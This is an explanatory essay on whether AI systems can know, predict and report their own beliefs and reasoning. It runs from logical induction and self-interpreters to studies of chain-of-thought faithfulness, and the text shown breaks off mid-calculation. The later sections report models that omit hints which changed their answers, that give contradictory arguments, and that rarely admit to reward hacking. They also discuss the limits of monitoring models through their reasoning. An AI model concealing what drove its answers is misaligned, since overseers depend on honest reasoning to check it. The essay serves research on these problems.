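Suppose G is now equivalent to "P(G) < 0.3". If P(G) were above 0.3, the system would be certain of that, so it would give G a probability of 0. If P(G) were below 0.3, it would give G a probability of 1. Both cases are contradictory, so P(G) must be exactly 0.3. The system is certain that P(G) lies between 0.2999 and 0.3001, and within any narrower range around 0.3, but not that it is exactly 0.3. As Yudkowsky describes it, the system gives a 30% chance that P(G) is a tiny bit under 0.3 and a 70% chance that it is a tiny bit over. *Walkthrough of "Definability of Truth in Probabilistic Logic"* reports the paper's conclusion that Tarski's result arises, in a sense, only because complete certainty requires perfect precision.

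The proof that such a P exists also relies on a fixed point. It matches each assignment of probabilities with all the assignments that are certain of every true statement "a < P(S) < b" about the original one. A theorem from topology guarantees that at least one assignment is matched with itself, so it is certain of every true statement of this form about itself.

The system's knowledge of its own probabilities can then be arbitrarily precise, though not exact. But the error, however small, can make the system certain of something false. The first version of G is equivalent to "P(G) < 1", and the weaker principle forces P(G) = 1. The system is therefore certain that P(G) is below 1, although P(G) is 1.

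The proof also doesn't provide a way to compute P. *At the Edge of Putnam's Program* (2026) describes a related limit in an older framework by Haim Gaifman and Marc Snir, which interprets the sentences of arithmetic as claims about the ordinary natural numbers. Arithmetic can't define a probability function of this kind for the whole language, because "has probability 1" would then define arithmetical truth, which Tarski's theorem rules out.

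The limitation most relevant to an assurance is that the system can't be certain of the reflection principle itself, even though its estimates of its own probabilities are almost perfectly accurate. According to the *Walkthrough*, a contradiction follows if P gives probability 1 to the general statement that P satisfies the principle.

Cieśliński, Horsten and Leitgeb (2022), in *Axioms for Typefree Subjective Probability*, found a similar obstacle in a system with a rule that anything it proves has probability 1. They proved that adding the axiom "If S has probability 1, then it has probability 1 that S has probability 1" makes the system inconsistent. The reverse axiom, "If it is certain that S is certain, then S is certain", is consistent. This fits with the MIRI result, because the one-way principle uses ranges that exclude their end points. If P(S) = 1, the principle makes the system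 certain that P(S) is above 0.999, but not that P(S) equals 1.

Catrin Campbell-Moore's *How to Express Self-Referential Probability* combines probabilities with Kripke's method. It uses a truth predicate to state the introspection principle, so that if it is *true* that S has a given probability, the system is certain that it does. The condition is undefined for sentences that Kripke's method leaves without a value. This preserves introspection for other sentences but brings back the gaps that Christiano and his co-authors wanted to avoid.

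### Logical induction

*A Formal Approach to the Problem of Logical Non-Omniscience* (Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues, 2017) describes a system that can compute its probabilities. This system, a *logical inductor*, revises them every day as a theorem prover works through the consequences of some axioms. Each probability serves as a price. A share in a sentence pays a dollar if the sentence is true and nothing if it is false, so a probability of 70% means the inductor will buy or sell a share for 70 cents. The inductor must set its prices so that no trader with a reasonably fast strategy can make unlimited profits while risking only a limited amount. The paper proves that an algorithm can do this.

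If the inductor kept making the same kind of mistake about its own probabilities, a trader could profit from the pattern. This leads to the *self-knowledge theorem*. Take a list of sentences S₁, S₂, S₃ and so on that a program can generate quickly, and ranges from aₙ to bₙ. On day n:

- If the inductor's probability for Sₙ is inside the range, and not too close to either end, it gives a probability near 1 to the statement that it is inside.
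- If the probability is outside the range, and not too close to it, the inductor gives that statement a probability near 0.

The margins and the errors both shrink to zero as n grows. For example, an inductor that gives Sₙ a probability of 70% will eventually be almost certain that its probability for Sₙ is between 69% and 71%.

The theorem holds even for sentences that resemble the liar paradox. For each day n, the diagonal lemma provides a sentence that is true if and only if the inductor gives it a probability below 50% on that day. Suppose the inductor kept pricing these sentences at about 40 cents. They would all be true, and a trader could buy a share in each and collect a dollar every time. At about 60 cents they would all be false, and a trader could profit by selling shares that turn out to be worthless. The inductor has to prevent both strategies, so its probabilities for these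 sentences approach 50%. Traders can't exploit the sudden switch from true to false at exactly 50 cents, because the rules require their orders to change only gradually as the price changes.

On any given day the sentence is still true or false, depending on whether the price is slightly below 50 cents. The inductor can't reliably predict which, and the margins in the self-knowledge theorem allow for this. Garrabrant and colleagues compare the inductor to a person whose friend has a precise brain scanner. The friend asks how likely the person is to assign this very claim a probability below 80% at ten o'clock tomorrow. As ten o'clock approaches, the person's confidence gets ever closer to 80%.

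An inductor can also vouch for its later beliefs. If it learns that it will later give a sentence a probability above 90%, it should now give the sentence a probability of at least about 90%. This fails if it learns about the later probability with perfect precision, because it could then work out the truth of a liar sentence about its later self and judge that sentence more accurately than its later self would. Garrabrant and colleagues therefore proved that an inductor trusts its later beliefs when its information about them is slightly imprecise.

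Löb's theorem also doesn't stop the inductor from trusting its theorem prover. If the axioms are consistent, the inductor's probability that the prover won't contradict itself within any stated number of steps that a program can compute, however large, approaches 1 over time. But its probability that the prover will never contradict itself stays below 1 even in the limit, because the axioms can't prove this, and the inductor's probabilities approach 1 only for statements the axioms can prove.

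The guarantees hold only in the long run, with no useful limit on how long that takes, and the algorithm wastes enormous amounts of computation. A language model isn't a logical inductor, so the theorem guarantees nothing about any particular model. But it does show that the paradoxes don't prevent a system from accurately reporting its own probabilities, which is the kind of self-knowledge that Song and colleagues looked for in language models and didn't find. The explanation must therefore lie in how those models work or how developers trained them.

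The theorem covers reports such as "I'm 70% sure", but not reports about how an answer was reached, such as "I chose the earlier date because I compared the two". Even the beliefs it covers depend on a description of the process that produces the inductor's probabilities. A sentence about those probabilities contains the inductor's whole program, and the inductor's theorem prover can check the sentence by working out what that program does.

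## Whether a system can simulate and predict itself

A logical inductor can compute its own probabilities because it has access to its own source code. Any program can have this access, by the same method Gödel used to construct sentences that refer to themselves.

### Programs that contain their own description

Consider this instruction:

Print the following text twice, the second time in quotation marks: "Print the following text twice, the second time in quotation marks:"

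Anyone who follows the instruction prints an exact copy of it. The same words appear once as an order and once, in quotation marks, as the text the order applies to, so no further copies are needed. Programmers call a program that prints its own text a *quine*, after the philosopher W. V. Quine.

A program can also do other things with its text. By the *recursion theorem*, which Stephen Kleene proved in 1938, for every program Q with two inputs there is a program e such that, for every input y,

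e(y) = Q(e, y).

A programmer can therefore write Q as if its first input were its own finished text, and the theorem provides a program for which this is true. The construction resembles that of the diagonal lemma:

1. Let S(x, z) be the operation that takes the text of a two-input program x and writes a one-input program, which runs x with z as the first input.
2. Let R(x, y) = Q(S(x, x), y), and let r be the text of R.
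3. Let e = S(r, r).

Running e on y means running R on r and y. By step 2 this gives Q(S(r, r), y), which is Q(e, y).

A program that has its own text can count the characters or search for a particular command, but finding out what it will output can be much harder. A program that computes the 10⁵⁰th decimal digit of π fits on a page and could print that page, but nobody knows the digit. Similarly, an AI agent with access to its own parameter file would have the same numbers as its developers, who still don't know which algorithms those numbers implement.

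A program can also use its own text to run itself on another input. Suppose that whenever program e is asked "What do you answer to y?", it runs itself on y and reports the result. Since y is shorter than the question that contains it, e can repeat this step only finitely many times before it reaches a different kind of input. If e halts on all other inputs, it also halts on these questions and answers them correctly.

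### Evaluating every program of a kind

It is harder for one program to evaluate all programs of its kind. A language model's run always ends, because each token takes a fixed number of layers and the text has a maximum length, so the relevant kind is programs that always halt. Ding and Zhang (2024), in *The Normalization Barrier Revisited*, give a short proof that no always-halting program can evaluate them all. Write ⌜f⌝ for the number that encodes the program f, and suppose that u always halts and that u(⌜f⌝, x) = f(x) for every always-halting f. Now define

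p(x) = u(x, x) + 1.

The program p always halts too, so u must evaluate it correctly. But then p(⌜p⌝) = u(⌜p⌝, ⌜p⌝) + 1 = p(⌜p⌝) + 1, which is impossible.

The proof also works for smaller classes, as long as a class that contains u also contains p. This condition can fail when the class has a size limit. For example, a program with a list of all the always-halting programs of up to a million characters could evaluate every one of them. But this program, u, would have to be almost a million characters long or longer. If it were shorter, p, which is only a few characters longer than u, would also be in the class, and the contradiction would return.

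Researchers in programming languages long took the theorem to mean that a language in which every program halts can't have a *self-interpreter*, an interpreter written in the language it interprets. But *Breaking Through the Normalization Barrier* (Brown and Palsberg, 2016) presents one for F-omega, a language in which every program halts. Each expression in F-omega has a type, such as "number" or "function from numbers to numbers", and a checker rejects expressions whose types don't fit together. The contradiction requires a program that applies other programs to their own codes, and the checker might reject that program.

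The logician Andrej Bauer replied that the result depends heavily on what counts as a self-interpreter. Brown and Palsberg's interpreter has to turn a program's code back into the program. They required that the code contain no unfinished computation and that different programs have different codes. In *A Brown-Palsberg self-interpreter for Gödel's System T* (2016), Bauer showed that practically any always-halting language that can encode numbers and pairs has a self-interpreter under this definition, and he built one for a much simpler language than F-omega. A code could, for instance, contain a lightly disguised copy of the program, which the interpreter would extract. Bauer conceded that his example abused the definition and lacked the good structure of Brown and Palsberg's, and he asked for a better definition.

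Brown and Palsberg (2017), in *Typed Self-Evaluation via Intensional Type Functions*, later distinguished *self-recognizers*, which recover a program from its code, from *self-evaluators*, which work out its result. Ding and Zhang considered a self-evaluator that, like an everyday interpreter, receives every program as plain data, checks the types itself, and returns either the result or an error message. They showed that F-omega can't contain one, at least if F-omega also has a way to join a program's code to the code of its input. They point out that this doesn't contradict the 2016 result. Someone who asks a model what it would do wants an evaluation, which a correct copy of the model's parameters wouldn't provide.

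### Why prediction can take longer than deciding

Lloyd (2013), in *A Turing test for free will*, used a similar argument to explain why people feel that a decision is open until they have made it. He defined a *decider* as a program that answers yes-or-no questions. Each decider has T steps to answer, where T depends on the lengths of the program and the question. If it hasn't answered by then, its answer counts as "no".

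No general method can always predict a decider's answer within the T steps the decider is allowed. Suppose one could. We could then build a decider g that takes the text of any decider, predicts what that decider would answer when given its own text, and answers the opposite. Ignoring the extra step for reversing the answer, g also finishes within T steps, so the method should predict g correctly too. But when g is given its own text, it answers the opposite of what the method predicts. A slower method can always be right, because it can run the decider until its deadline and observe the result.

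Lloyd concludes that it is "less efficient to simulate yourself than it is simply to be yourself". The proof doesn't support this as a general claim. It concerns prediction methods that work for every decider, and shows only that they are sometimes slower than deciding. A decider that counts to a billion and then answers "yes" can be predicted in a moment. Lloyd's own anecdote is another counterexample. For years he studied the menu at a restaurant in Santa Fe, feeling that he might choose anything, while his wife knew he would order the chile rellenos. A model could likewise report "I always recommend the first hotel on the list" without simulating any recommendation.

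Krumm and Müller (2021), in *Computational irreducibility and compatibilism*, dispute what Lloyd infers about free will, but not his theorem. They imagine a cook, John, who remembers his late wife one morning and makes a Canadian omelette. A computer locked in a safe has simulated John and his apartment and reached the same result. Krumm and Müller argue that whether John chose freely can't depend on whether the computer finished before or after breakfast. They ask instead whether the simulation had to contain something that corresponds to John's memory of his wife. They conjecture that a universal computer can typically reproduce another process's outputs only by simulating it almost step by step, but they haven't settled whether this is true.

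Their question also applies to self-prediction. When a model predicts its own behaviour correctly, we can't tell from its success rate alone whether it ran the process that would produce that behaviour or used a shortcut like the one Lloyd's wife used.

### A transformer inside a transformer

A transformer that simulates another can need many more parameters than the one it simulates. *Trainable Transformer in Transformer* (Panigrahi, Malladi and colleagues, 2023) describes a network of just under 2 billion parameters that can simulate a model of 125 million in a single pass. That is about 16 times as many parameters, but the outer network also fine-tunes the inner one during the pass. Because the inner model's parameters have to change, the design stores them in the outer network's activations instead of its fixed parameters. In a design of this kind, multiplying a list of 768 activations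 by a list of 768 inner-model parameters and adding up the results takes about 1.7 million parameters. Earlier designs needed at least 6.4 million for the same step, and trillions for a whole model.

*Fixed Universal Transformers* (Liu, Andoni and Hsu, 2026) studies a network with fixed internal parameters that can run any transformer of a given shape. The description of the target model goes into the embedding, the table that turns each token into a list of numbers. How long these lists need to be depends on the target's number of *attention heads*, which are attention steps that a layer carries out in parallel. For a target with 12 layers, one head in each, and lists of 768 numbers throughout, the paper's formula gives 19,968 numbers per list as enough for the universal network, or 26 times as many. The smallest GPT-2 has 12 heads in each layer, and for a simplified model of that shape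 the formula gives about 8 × 10¹⁵ numbers per list.

The number is so large because information can take 12¹² routes through the heads, and the construction reserves space for each. Liu and colleagues also proved that any method that reproduces the target's attention patterns needs lists of at least 12⁶ numbers, about 3 million, for this many heads and layers. Methods that don't reproduce those patterns might need shorter lists. The exact construction doesn't cover layer normalisation, a standard step that rescales activations, so these figures illustrate how the required space grows but don't apply to GPT-2 itself.

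A model that only has to predict itself can avoid most of this overhead because it already has the parameters it needs. Panigrahi and colleagues note that the straightforward way to simulate a model's forward pass is to give the simulator the same parameters and run it. If a question quotes a prompt and asks how the model would respond, the layers that would produce the response can also process the quoted prompt.

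The number of layers is a tighter constraint. To predict the second letter of its response in a single pass, a model has to work out the response in its earlier layers and find the letter in later ones. A 200-token response normally takes 200 passes, each dependent on the tokens before it, so a single pass usually has too few layers to simulate it. A model allowed to write before answering can avoid the problem by producing the response and then inspecting it, but this takes at least as long as responding.

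### What no device can infer about itself

A system can fail to predict itself even with unlimited computing resources. Wolpert (2007), *Physical limits of inference*, defines an *inference device* as anything with a setup, such as the question and the program someone gives it, and a yes-or-no conclusion. The device infers a quantity if, for each possible value, some setup guarantees a correct answer to "Does the quantity have this value?" This definition is generous because it counts a device as inferring a quantity even when its answers are right by accident.

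No device can infer its own conclusion. If it is asked "Will your conclusion be 'no'?", both "yes" and "no" are wrong. Similarly, a model can't correctly judge the sentence "The model won't call this sentence true." More computing power or time doesn't help. Loading the correct answer into the device beforehand doesn't help either, because giving that answer as its conclusion would make the answer wrong.

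Wolpert also proves that two devices can't both infer each other if they are distinguishable, meaning that no setup of one rules out any setup of the other. *Constraints on physical reality arising from a formalization of knowledge* (Wolpert, 2017) illustrates this with two people, Bob and Alice. Bob must say whether Alice is answering "yes", and Alice must say whether Bob is answering "no". If Bob is right, their answers match, but if Alice is right, their answers differ, so they can't both be right. Two AI models that monitor each other therefore can't both be infallible, however capable they are.

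For any particular quantity that can vary, however, some device can infer it. The question a device cannot answer correctly is one that depends on the device's own answer, as the liar sentence depends on its own truth value. "Will I recommend the first hotel?" becomes such a question only if the recommendation depends on the forecast in a way that makes the forecast wrong, such as when the system always does the opposite of what it predicts.

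### Forecasts that defeat themselves

A user can make a model's choice depend on its own forecast with a single instruction: "Predict whether you will choose A or B, and then choose the other one." If the model obeys, any forecast of A or B will be false. An observer who has seen the forecast can still predict the choice perfectly, and the model can correctly state, "I will choose whichever option I don't forecast."

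Reporting a probability gives the model another way out. Suppose it reports a probability p of choosing A, and let r(p) be the actual probability that it chooses A after making this report. The report is correct if r(p) = p. If the model leans away from its forecast, so that r(p) = 1 − p, the only correct report is given by

p = 1 − p, so p = 1/2.

A correct report exists whenever r is continuous, meaning that small changes in the report cause only small changes in the behaviour. The difference r(p) − p is at least 0 when p = 0, because r(0) is at least 0, and at most 0 when p = 1, because r(1) is at most 1. Since the difference is continuous, it must equal zero for some p from 0 to 1, and the report is correct at that p. Herbert Simon used this kind of argument in 1954 to show that a published election forecast can be right even if voters react to it.

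| Probability of choosing A after a report of p | Correct reports |
|---|---|
| 1 − p | 1/2 |
| 0.9 − 0.6p | 0.5625 |
| p | every probability |
| 1 if p is below 1/2, otherwise 0 | none |

The last row restates the original instruction. It has no correct report because the behaviour jumps at 1/2. In the third row, any report is correct because making it causes the behaviour it describes, just as making a promise can lead someone to do what they promised.

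The continuity assumption may not hold for a language model, because "56%" and "57%" are different strings of tokens and the model may respond to them quite differently. If the response is smooth, rounding does little harm. In the second row, for example, a report of 56% leads to A 56.4% of the time. But to find the correct report, the model has to predict accurately how it responds to its own forecasts. Researchers could measure these responses by writing different forecasts into the conversation and recording what the model chooses after each one.

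### Training a model to predict itself

Most questions about a model's behaviour don't have this problem, so experiments can test whether the model can answer them. In an early experiment, *Looking Inward* (Binder, Chua and colleagues, 2025) tested whether a model can predict its own answers better than another model trained on those answers.

The questions were hypothetical. For example, the researchers would have a model continue the list "Laos, Peru, Fiji". In a separate conversation, they would ask it what the second character of its response to that prompt would be. If the model continued the list with "Togo", the correct answer was "o". Other questions were about whether a number would be odd or even, or whether the model would choose the more wealth-seeking option. The models had to answer without writing out their reasoning, so they couldn't produce the response first and then read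 off the letter.

Before fine-tuning, the models predicted their own behaviour about as well as they would have by always guessing the most common answer. Binder and colleagues then fine-tuned each model on 30,000 examples of its own behaviour, drawn from six sets of tasks, and tested it on six other sets. GPT-4o's accuracy rose from 32.6% to 49.4%.

This improvement could come from patterns in the examples, which any capable model might learn. To test this, the researchers trained a second model on the same number and mix of examples of the first model's behaviour. Llama 70B predicted itself with 48.5% accuracy, while GPT-4o, which was generally more capable, predicted Llama with only 31.8% accuracy. GPT-4o predicted itself with 49.4% accuracy, while Llama predicted GPT-4o with 36.6%. More data didn't close the gap in predicting Llama, as GPT-4o's accuracy levelled off at 35.2% after about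 10,000 examples. However, GPT-3.5 had an advantage of only 0.8 percentage points in predicting itself.

The self-trained models also learned about the probabilities of their alternative answers, although their training examples showed only the most likely answer. Suppose a model asked for an animal writes "cat" 60% of the time, "bear" 30% and "bat" 10%. When predicting the second character of its answer, it should give "a" a probability of 70%. On a task with animals, self-training reduced Llama's average error in such probabilities from 23.0 to 8.7 percentage points, while GPT-4o, trained on Llama's behaviour, still had an error of 21.3.

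In another test, Binder and colleagues changed GPT-4o's behaviour after it had learned to predict itself, by fine-tuning it on 1,000 responses from Claude 3.5 Sonnet without any hypothetical questions. On new prompts where its behaviour had changed, its predictions matched the new behaviour only 35.4% of the time, but this was more often than they matched the old behaviour (21.7%). If it had only memorised facts about itself, its predictions should have stayed closer to the old behaviour.

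Binder and colleagues suggest that the models simulate themselves. Given the text "Near the summits of Mount", a model might work out "Fuji" in some layers and find its second letter, "u", in later ones. The researchers didn't look for these steps in the activations, but the models' failures fit the suggestion. The models had trouble predicting the third word of a response or the name of the main character in a story they would write. They also couldn't tell whether their answers would be biased towards an opinion. Training on the hypothetical questions didn't consistently improve performance on less similar tasks, such as coordinating with copies of themselves.

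### Does the advantage come from introspection?

GPT-4o and Llama differ in many ways, so a model's advantage in predicting itself may come only from its similarity to itself, as Song and colleagues argue. Lindsey accepts that models predict themselves better than they predict others, and attributes this to a model's access to its own learned abstractions. On his reading, the results don't show that a model is aware of its own processing.

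*Can LLMs Introspect?* (2026) makes a similar distinction, requiring both privileged access and *second-order computation*, in which the model monitors the process behind its output. Self-simulation could meet the first condition without the second. To predict the second letter of its own answer, "Fuji", a model needs its tendency to write "Fuji", which another model may lack, but it doesn't need to observe how that tendency works. Self-simulation would therefore be enough to predict what the model will do, but it wouldn't support a report about why the model does it.

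Later studies disagree about whether even the first condition holds. *Would this change your answer?* (2026) repeated the comparison with two smaller models, Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B. The models judged yes-or-no claims about their own behaviour, including how it would change if the prompt were different. Training made them much better at this, but a model trained on the other's behaviour judged claims about that behaviour just as accurately as the other model did. Small models may lack an ability that larger ones have, as GPT-3.5's tiny advantage also suggests, but the different tasks could also explain why the results differ.

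Models' explanations provide evidence for privileged access. *A Positive Case for Faithfulness* (2026) measured how much an explanation of one answer helps to predict the model's other answers. A model's own explanations helped more than explanations by models from other families, even when those models were stronger. Some models may have benefited from access to their written reasoning, but the Gemma 3 models, which don't write out reasoning first, also showed the effect. Because the other explanations came from different model families, greater similarity could explain part of the effect here as well.

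Blandfort and Pawar gave models a record of their own measured behaviour in other evaluations. The models' predictions of their own rates correlated at 0.19 with the actual rates, while Claude Sonnet 4, acting as an outside analyst with the same records, reached 0.28. Models also predicted no better from their own records than from another model's. These models had not been trained to predict themselves, and many of the questions were about long tasks with tools, where the model saw only the beginning of the task. Even a model that could simulate its next reply perfectly wouldn't know what the tools would return.

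## Whether chain of thought describes the reasoning or does it

Binder and colleagues had their models answer without writing anything first. Reasoning models write before they answer, and later tokens can build on that text as working memory. The text is also a self-report, because a reader will take a line such as "391 is 17 times 23" as an account of how the model reached its answer.

Text can describe reasoning without being used to carry it out, and vice versa. A pupil who copies a neighbour's answer and then writes out a correct derivation has described a method he didn't use. An accountant who jots down unlabelled subtotals has used them to compute, but other people may not be able to tell from them what she did.

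### Why some problems need written steps

Within a single run of a transformer, each layer receives only what the layer below it produced, even through attention. If a result first appears in the last layer, it isn't available to any layer at a later position. To build on that result, the model has to write a token, which then enters the first layer like any other input. *Chain of Thought Monitorability* (2025), a position paper on overseeing AI systems through their written reasoning, concludes that long serial chains of reasoning in a transformer must pass through the text.

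Complexity theory makes this more precise by comparing networks with *circuits*, which are arrangements of simple gates that each combine some bits into one. A circuit's depth is the number of gates on the longest path from input to output. In *The Parallelism Tradeoff*, Merrill and Sabharwal (2023) proved that a transformer with a fixed number of layers, answering without a chain of thought, can solve only problems in the class TC⁰. Circuits can solve these problems with a depth that stays fixed as the input grows and a number of gates that grows no faster than a power of the input's length. Each gate computes "and", "or", "not" or "most of these are 1". The proof assumes that the precision of the network's numbers grows no faster than the logarithm of the input's length.

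Suppose five cups stand in a row with a ball under one of them, and you have to work out where the ball ends up after a list of swaps such as "swap cups 2 and 5". A person would follow the swaps one at a time. A circuit can be faster by grouping the swaps into pairs, working out the joint effect of every pair at once, and then combining the results in pairs the same way. Each round halves the number of items, so 4,096 swaps take 12 rounds (2¹² = 4,096). Other circuits might combine more items per round, but most complexity theorists believe that TC⁰ is smaller than a class called NC¹. If it is, no fixed depth is enough for lists of every length, because tracking the ball is one of the hardest problems in NC¹.

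The problem becomes easy if the model writes down the ball's position after each swap, because it can then work out each new position from the previous one and a single swap. Zhiyuan Li and colleagues (2024) proved a more general result in *Chain of Thought Empowers Transformers to Solve Inherently Serial Problems*. A transformer of fixed depth that writes T tokens before it answers can solve any problem that a circuit with T gates can solve. In essence, it writes the output of one gate per token.

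Both theorems concern inputs that grow without limit, while a real model has a maximum input length. We can't use them to determine the length at which a particular model will fail without writing out its steps, and a deep network may handle long inputs without doing so, as the pairwise method shows. The positive result proves only that suitable parameters exist, not that training will find them.

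### What the proof leaves open

In the construction by Li and colleagues, tokens are symbols for the values of gates. If we renamed the symbols consistently, the network would solve the same problems. The proof requires the text to carry information about intermediate results, but the words need not mean what an English reader would take them to mean.

Pretraining makes it likely that the words in a chain of thought have their ordinary meaning. A model that has learned from human text will tend to use "3" as people do, because its ability to continue a calculation comes from examples in which "3" meant three. This is a good reason to read a chain of thought at face value as a first guess, though further training could weaken it.

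Even when the words have their ordinary meaning, they cover only the results the model passes from one token to the next. "Cup 3, cup 5, cup 5" gives the ball's positions but not how the network computed each swap. A list of steps also doesn't explain why the model took those steps and not others. If a user says the answer is probably C, that may lead the model to write arguments for C, all of which may be real steps towards the answer.

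The proof also covers only problems that require more serial steps than the network's layers can perform. A multiple-choice question about chemistry may not be one of them. If it isn't, the model can compute its answer while processing the question, and the text that follows may not affect it.

### How much one token can carry

A token holds far less information than the activations that produce it. A choice among V tokens conveys at most log₂ V bits. GPT-2 and GPT-3 both have a vocabulary of 50,257 tokens, so each token conveys at most 15.6 bits. Computers commonly use 16 bits to store just one of the many numbers in an activation.

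| | Smallest GPT-2 | Largest GPT-3 |
|---|---|---|
| Numbers in one activation | 768 | 12,288 |
| Bits in one activation | 12,288 | 196,608 |
| Most bits in one token | 15.6 | 15.6 |
| Ratio | about 790 | about 12,600 |

While the smallest GPT-2 writes a thousand tokens, its twelve layers produce 12,000 activation vectors. The tokens can hold at most about 15,600 bits, little more than one of those vectors holds.

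These figures measure storage capacity, and both activations and tokens carry less usable information than that. A network can't use every tiny difference between two activations. A token with probability p conveys −log₂ p bits to someone who knows the model's probabilities, so a token with a 50% chance conveys one bit and a token with a 99% chance conveys almost nothing. Later positions can still read the activations through attention after the model writes a token, so the token is a bottleneck only on the path from the last layer back to the first.

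A chain of thought can't be a complete record of a model's computation, but it can still be faithful. For example, whether a hint changed the answer is a yes-or-no fact. Writing "I relied on the hint" takes only a few tokens, so a lack of space doesn't explain why a model leaves it out.

### Biased prompts and damaged reasoning

The best-known demonstration of the problem is *Language Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (Turpin et al., 2023), which tested GPT-3.5 and Claude 1.0 on 13 sets of multiple-choice questions. Some prompts began with worked examples in which the right answer was always option A, and in others the user suggested an answer. These biases lowered accuracy by as much as 36 percentage points, and the models wrote plausible arguments for the wrong answers they had been led to. Only one of the 426 explanations reviewed for such answers mentioned the bias. Like the position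 of the stockings on Nisbett and Wilson's table, the position of the right answer in the examples influenced choices that were then explained by other reasons.

Unlike Turpin and colleagues, who changed the question and read the reasoning, Lanham and colleagues (2023), in *Measuring Faithfulness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*, tested whether changing a Claude model's reasoning changed its answer. They cut the reasoning short at various points, or inserted a mistake and let the model continue from there. If the answer stays the same when most of the reasoning is missing, the missing part was probably not needed.

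On three of eight sets of questions, all fairly easy science questions, writing out the reasoning changed the final answer less than 10% of the time. On a set of algebra word problems, it changed the answer more than 60% of the time. This is roughly what we would expect from the theory of circuits, since algebra needs more steps in sequence. Replacing the reasoning with meaningless filler of the same length did not improve accuracy, so the models weren't just benefiting from extra time. On most tasks, larger models depended less on their written reasoning than smaller ones did.

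These interventions test whether the model uses the text as working memory, but they are weaker tests of whether the text accurately describes its reasoning. If the model's answer stays the same after someone inserts a mistake, the model may have detected the mistake and recomputed the step. If the answer changes when someone damages the text, the model does use the text, but the undamaged version may still have left out why the model argued for its original answer.

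### Hints in reasoning models

The models of 2023 had no special training in written reasoning. Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think*, tested two models that had this training, Claude 3.7 Sonnet and DeepSeek-R1. They asked each question with and without a hint, kept the cases where the hint changed the model's answer to the hinted option, and checked whether the chain of thought acknowledged the hint. The six types of hint included a user's suggestion, an answer in the question's metadata, and information the model was not supposed to have.

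Claude acknowledged the hint in 25% of these cases and DeepSeek-R1 in 39%. The chains of thought that didn't mention the hint were longer on average than those that did, which is again evidence against the idea that models left it out for lack of room. Reinforcement learning that rewarded right answers raised the rates a little, but the improvement soon levelled off. *Lie to Me* reports that when this kind of training taught models to exploit hints for reward, they mentioned doing so less than 2% of the time.

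In *Lie to Me*, Richard Young tested the same six types of hint on twelve open-weight reasoning models, whose parameters anyone can download or run. Each model answered 498 questions seven times, once without a hint and once with each type, for a total of 41,832 runs. The hint changed the answer in 10,276 of them. The rate at which models acknowledged the hint ranged from 39.7% for ByteDance's Seed-1.6-Flash to 89.9% for DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale. The developer and training method predicted a model's rate better than its size did.

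With such a range, no single figure describes how often reasoning models acknowledge using a hint, and the rate can also vary within one model. Young cites a study by Cornish and Rogers in which DeepSeek-R1 solved 445 logic puzzles, acknowledging harmful hints 94.6% of the time and helpful ones less than 2% of the time. The model may have to address a hint in writing when it conflicts with its own working, but not when it agrees.

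Young had expected the hints about metadata and grading to go unmentioned most often. Instead, the hints mentioned least often were appeals to consistency (35.5%) and users' suggestions (53.9%). This is a problem for anyone who uses chains of thought to detect flattery, since a user's opinion is the most common of these influences in ordinary conversation.

A keyword search also found words acknowledging the hint in about 87.5% of the reasoning texts but in only about 28.6% of the final answers that users would normally see. Young takes this to mean that the models recognise the hint's influence and then suppress it. That may be too strong, because a final answer is usually short and leaves out most of the working. The comparison would need a check on how often the final answers repeat other considerations from the reasoning.

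The measurements are also uncertain. When Young applied three automatic classifiers to the same 10,276 cases, their overall rates of acknowledgment differed by up to 12.9 percentage points. For users' suggestions, one pair of classifiers agreed barely more often than chance, scoring 0.06 on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement. Part of the difference between published rates may therefore come from how researchers decide what counts as an acknowledgment. For example, if a model writes "the user suggests C, but let me check" and then chooses C, it isn't obvious whether it has admitted the suggestion's influence or denied it.

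### Contradictory answers to reversed questions

A model might behave differently when nobody has planted a hint in the question. *Chain-of-Thought Reasoning in the Wild Is Not Always Faithful* (Arcuschin et al., 2025) tested models on ordinary questions in reversed pairs, such as "Was film A released later than film B?" and "Was film B released later than film A?" Unless the dates are the same, exactly one answer is "yes". Some models still answered "yes" to both, or "no" to both, and gave an orderly argument each time. Sometimes they changed the facts between the two answers, for instance by giving the same film different release dates.

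Random mistakes would produce some contradictions, so the researchers sampled many answers to each question and counted only pairs where the model leaned consistently towards one answer. The rate was 13% for GPT-4o-mini and 7% for Claude 3.5 Haiku. It was much lower for stronger models, at 0.37% for DeepSeek-R1 and 0.04% for Claude 3.7 Sonnet when it wrote out its reasoning first.

The last figure doesn't contradict the 25% that Chen and colleagues found for the same model, because the two rates have different denominators. Chen and colleagues counted only cases where a hint had changed the answer. Arcuschin and colleagues counted all pairs, including the great majority in which the model recalled or worked out the facts. Claude 3.7 Sonnet was seldom biased on these questions, so the low rate doesn't show that it would have reported a bias.

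A contradiction between a model's arguments is stronger evidence of falsehood than an omission. If a model argues for "yes" using one release date, then argues for "yes" to the reversed question using a different date for the same work, at least one argument is wrong. The consistent lean towards "yes" suggests a cause that neither argument mentions, but doesn't reveal what it is. The model may have recalled a date incorrectly because it was already inclined to say "yes", in which case the false date was a real step in the computation.

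### Incomplete or false?

Zaman and Srivastava argue that a chain of thought that doesn't mention a hint is often incomplete rather than unfaithful. They first reproduced the standard result on three small models from the Llama and Gemma families, using as hints a Stanford professor's opinion, a line of metadata, or black squares that marked the answer. By the usual measure, at least 80% of the chains of thought were unfaithful. They then applied other tests to the ones labeled unfaithful.

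One test was to replace the whole written reasoning with three dots. If the answer changed, the reasoning had contributed to it. The answer changed in more than 20% of cases in many settings, and in 60% of cases for one model with the black squares. In another test, the researchers trained the model to unlearn a single step of its reasoning, then asked for the answer without any written reasoning. If the answer changes, this suggests that the step reflects something in the model's parameters that the answer depends on. For Llama-3.2-3B, at least half of the reasoning texts they could test contained a step that changed the answer when unlearned.

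They also had the models write many texts for each question and estimated the chance that at least one of k texts would mention the hint. When the hint was the professor's opinion, the chance with 16 texts came close to 90% for the Gemma model but stayed below 50% for the others. For the metadata and black-square hints, more texts made little difference. They then used causal mediation analysis, which separates the part of an effect that passes through an intermediate stage from the part that doesn't. Some of the hint's effect on the answer passed through the text even when the text never mentioned the hint.

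The sampling experiment supports their conclusion less than it may seem to. Suppose a model mentions the hint in 13% of its texts, at the same rate on every question. The chance of at least one mention in 16 texts is then

1 − 0.87¹⁶ ≈ 0.89,

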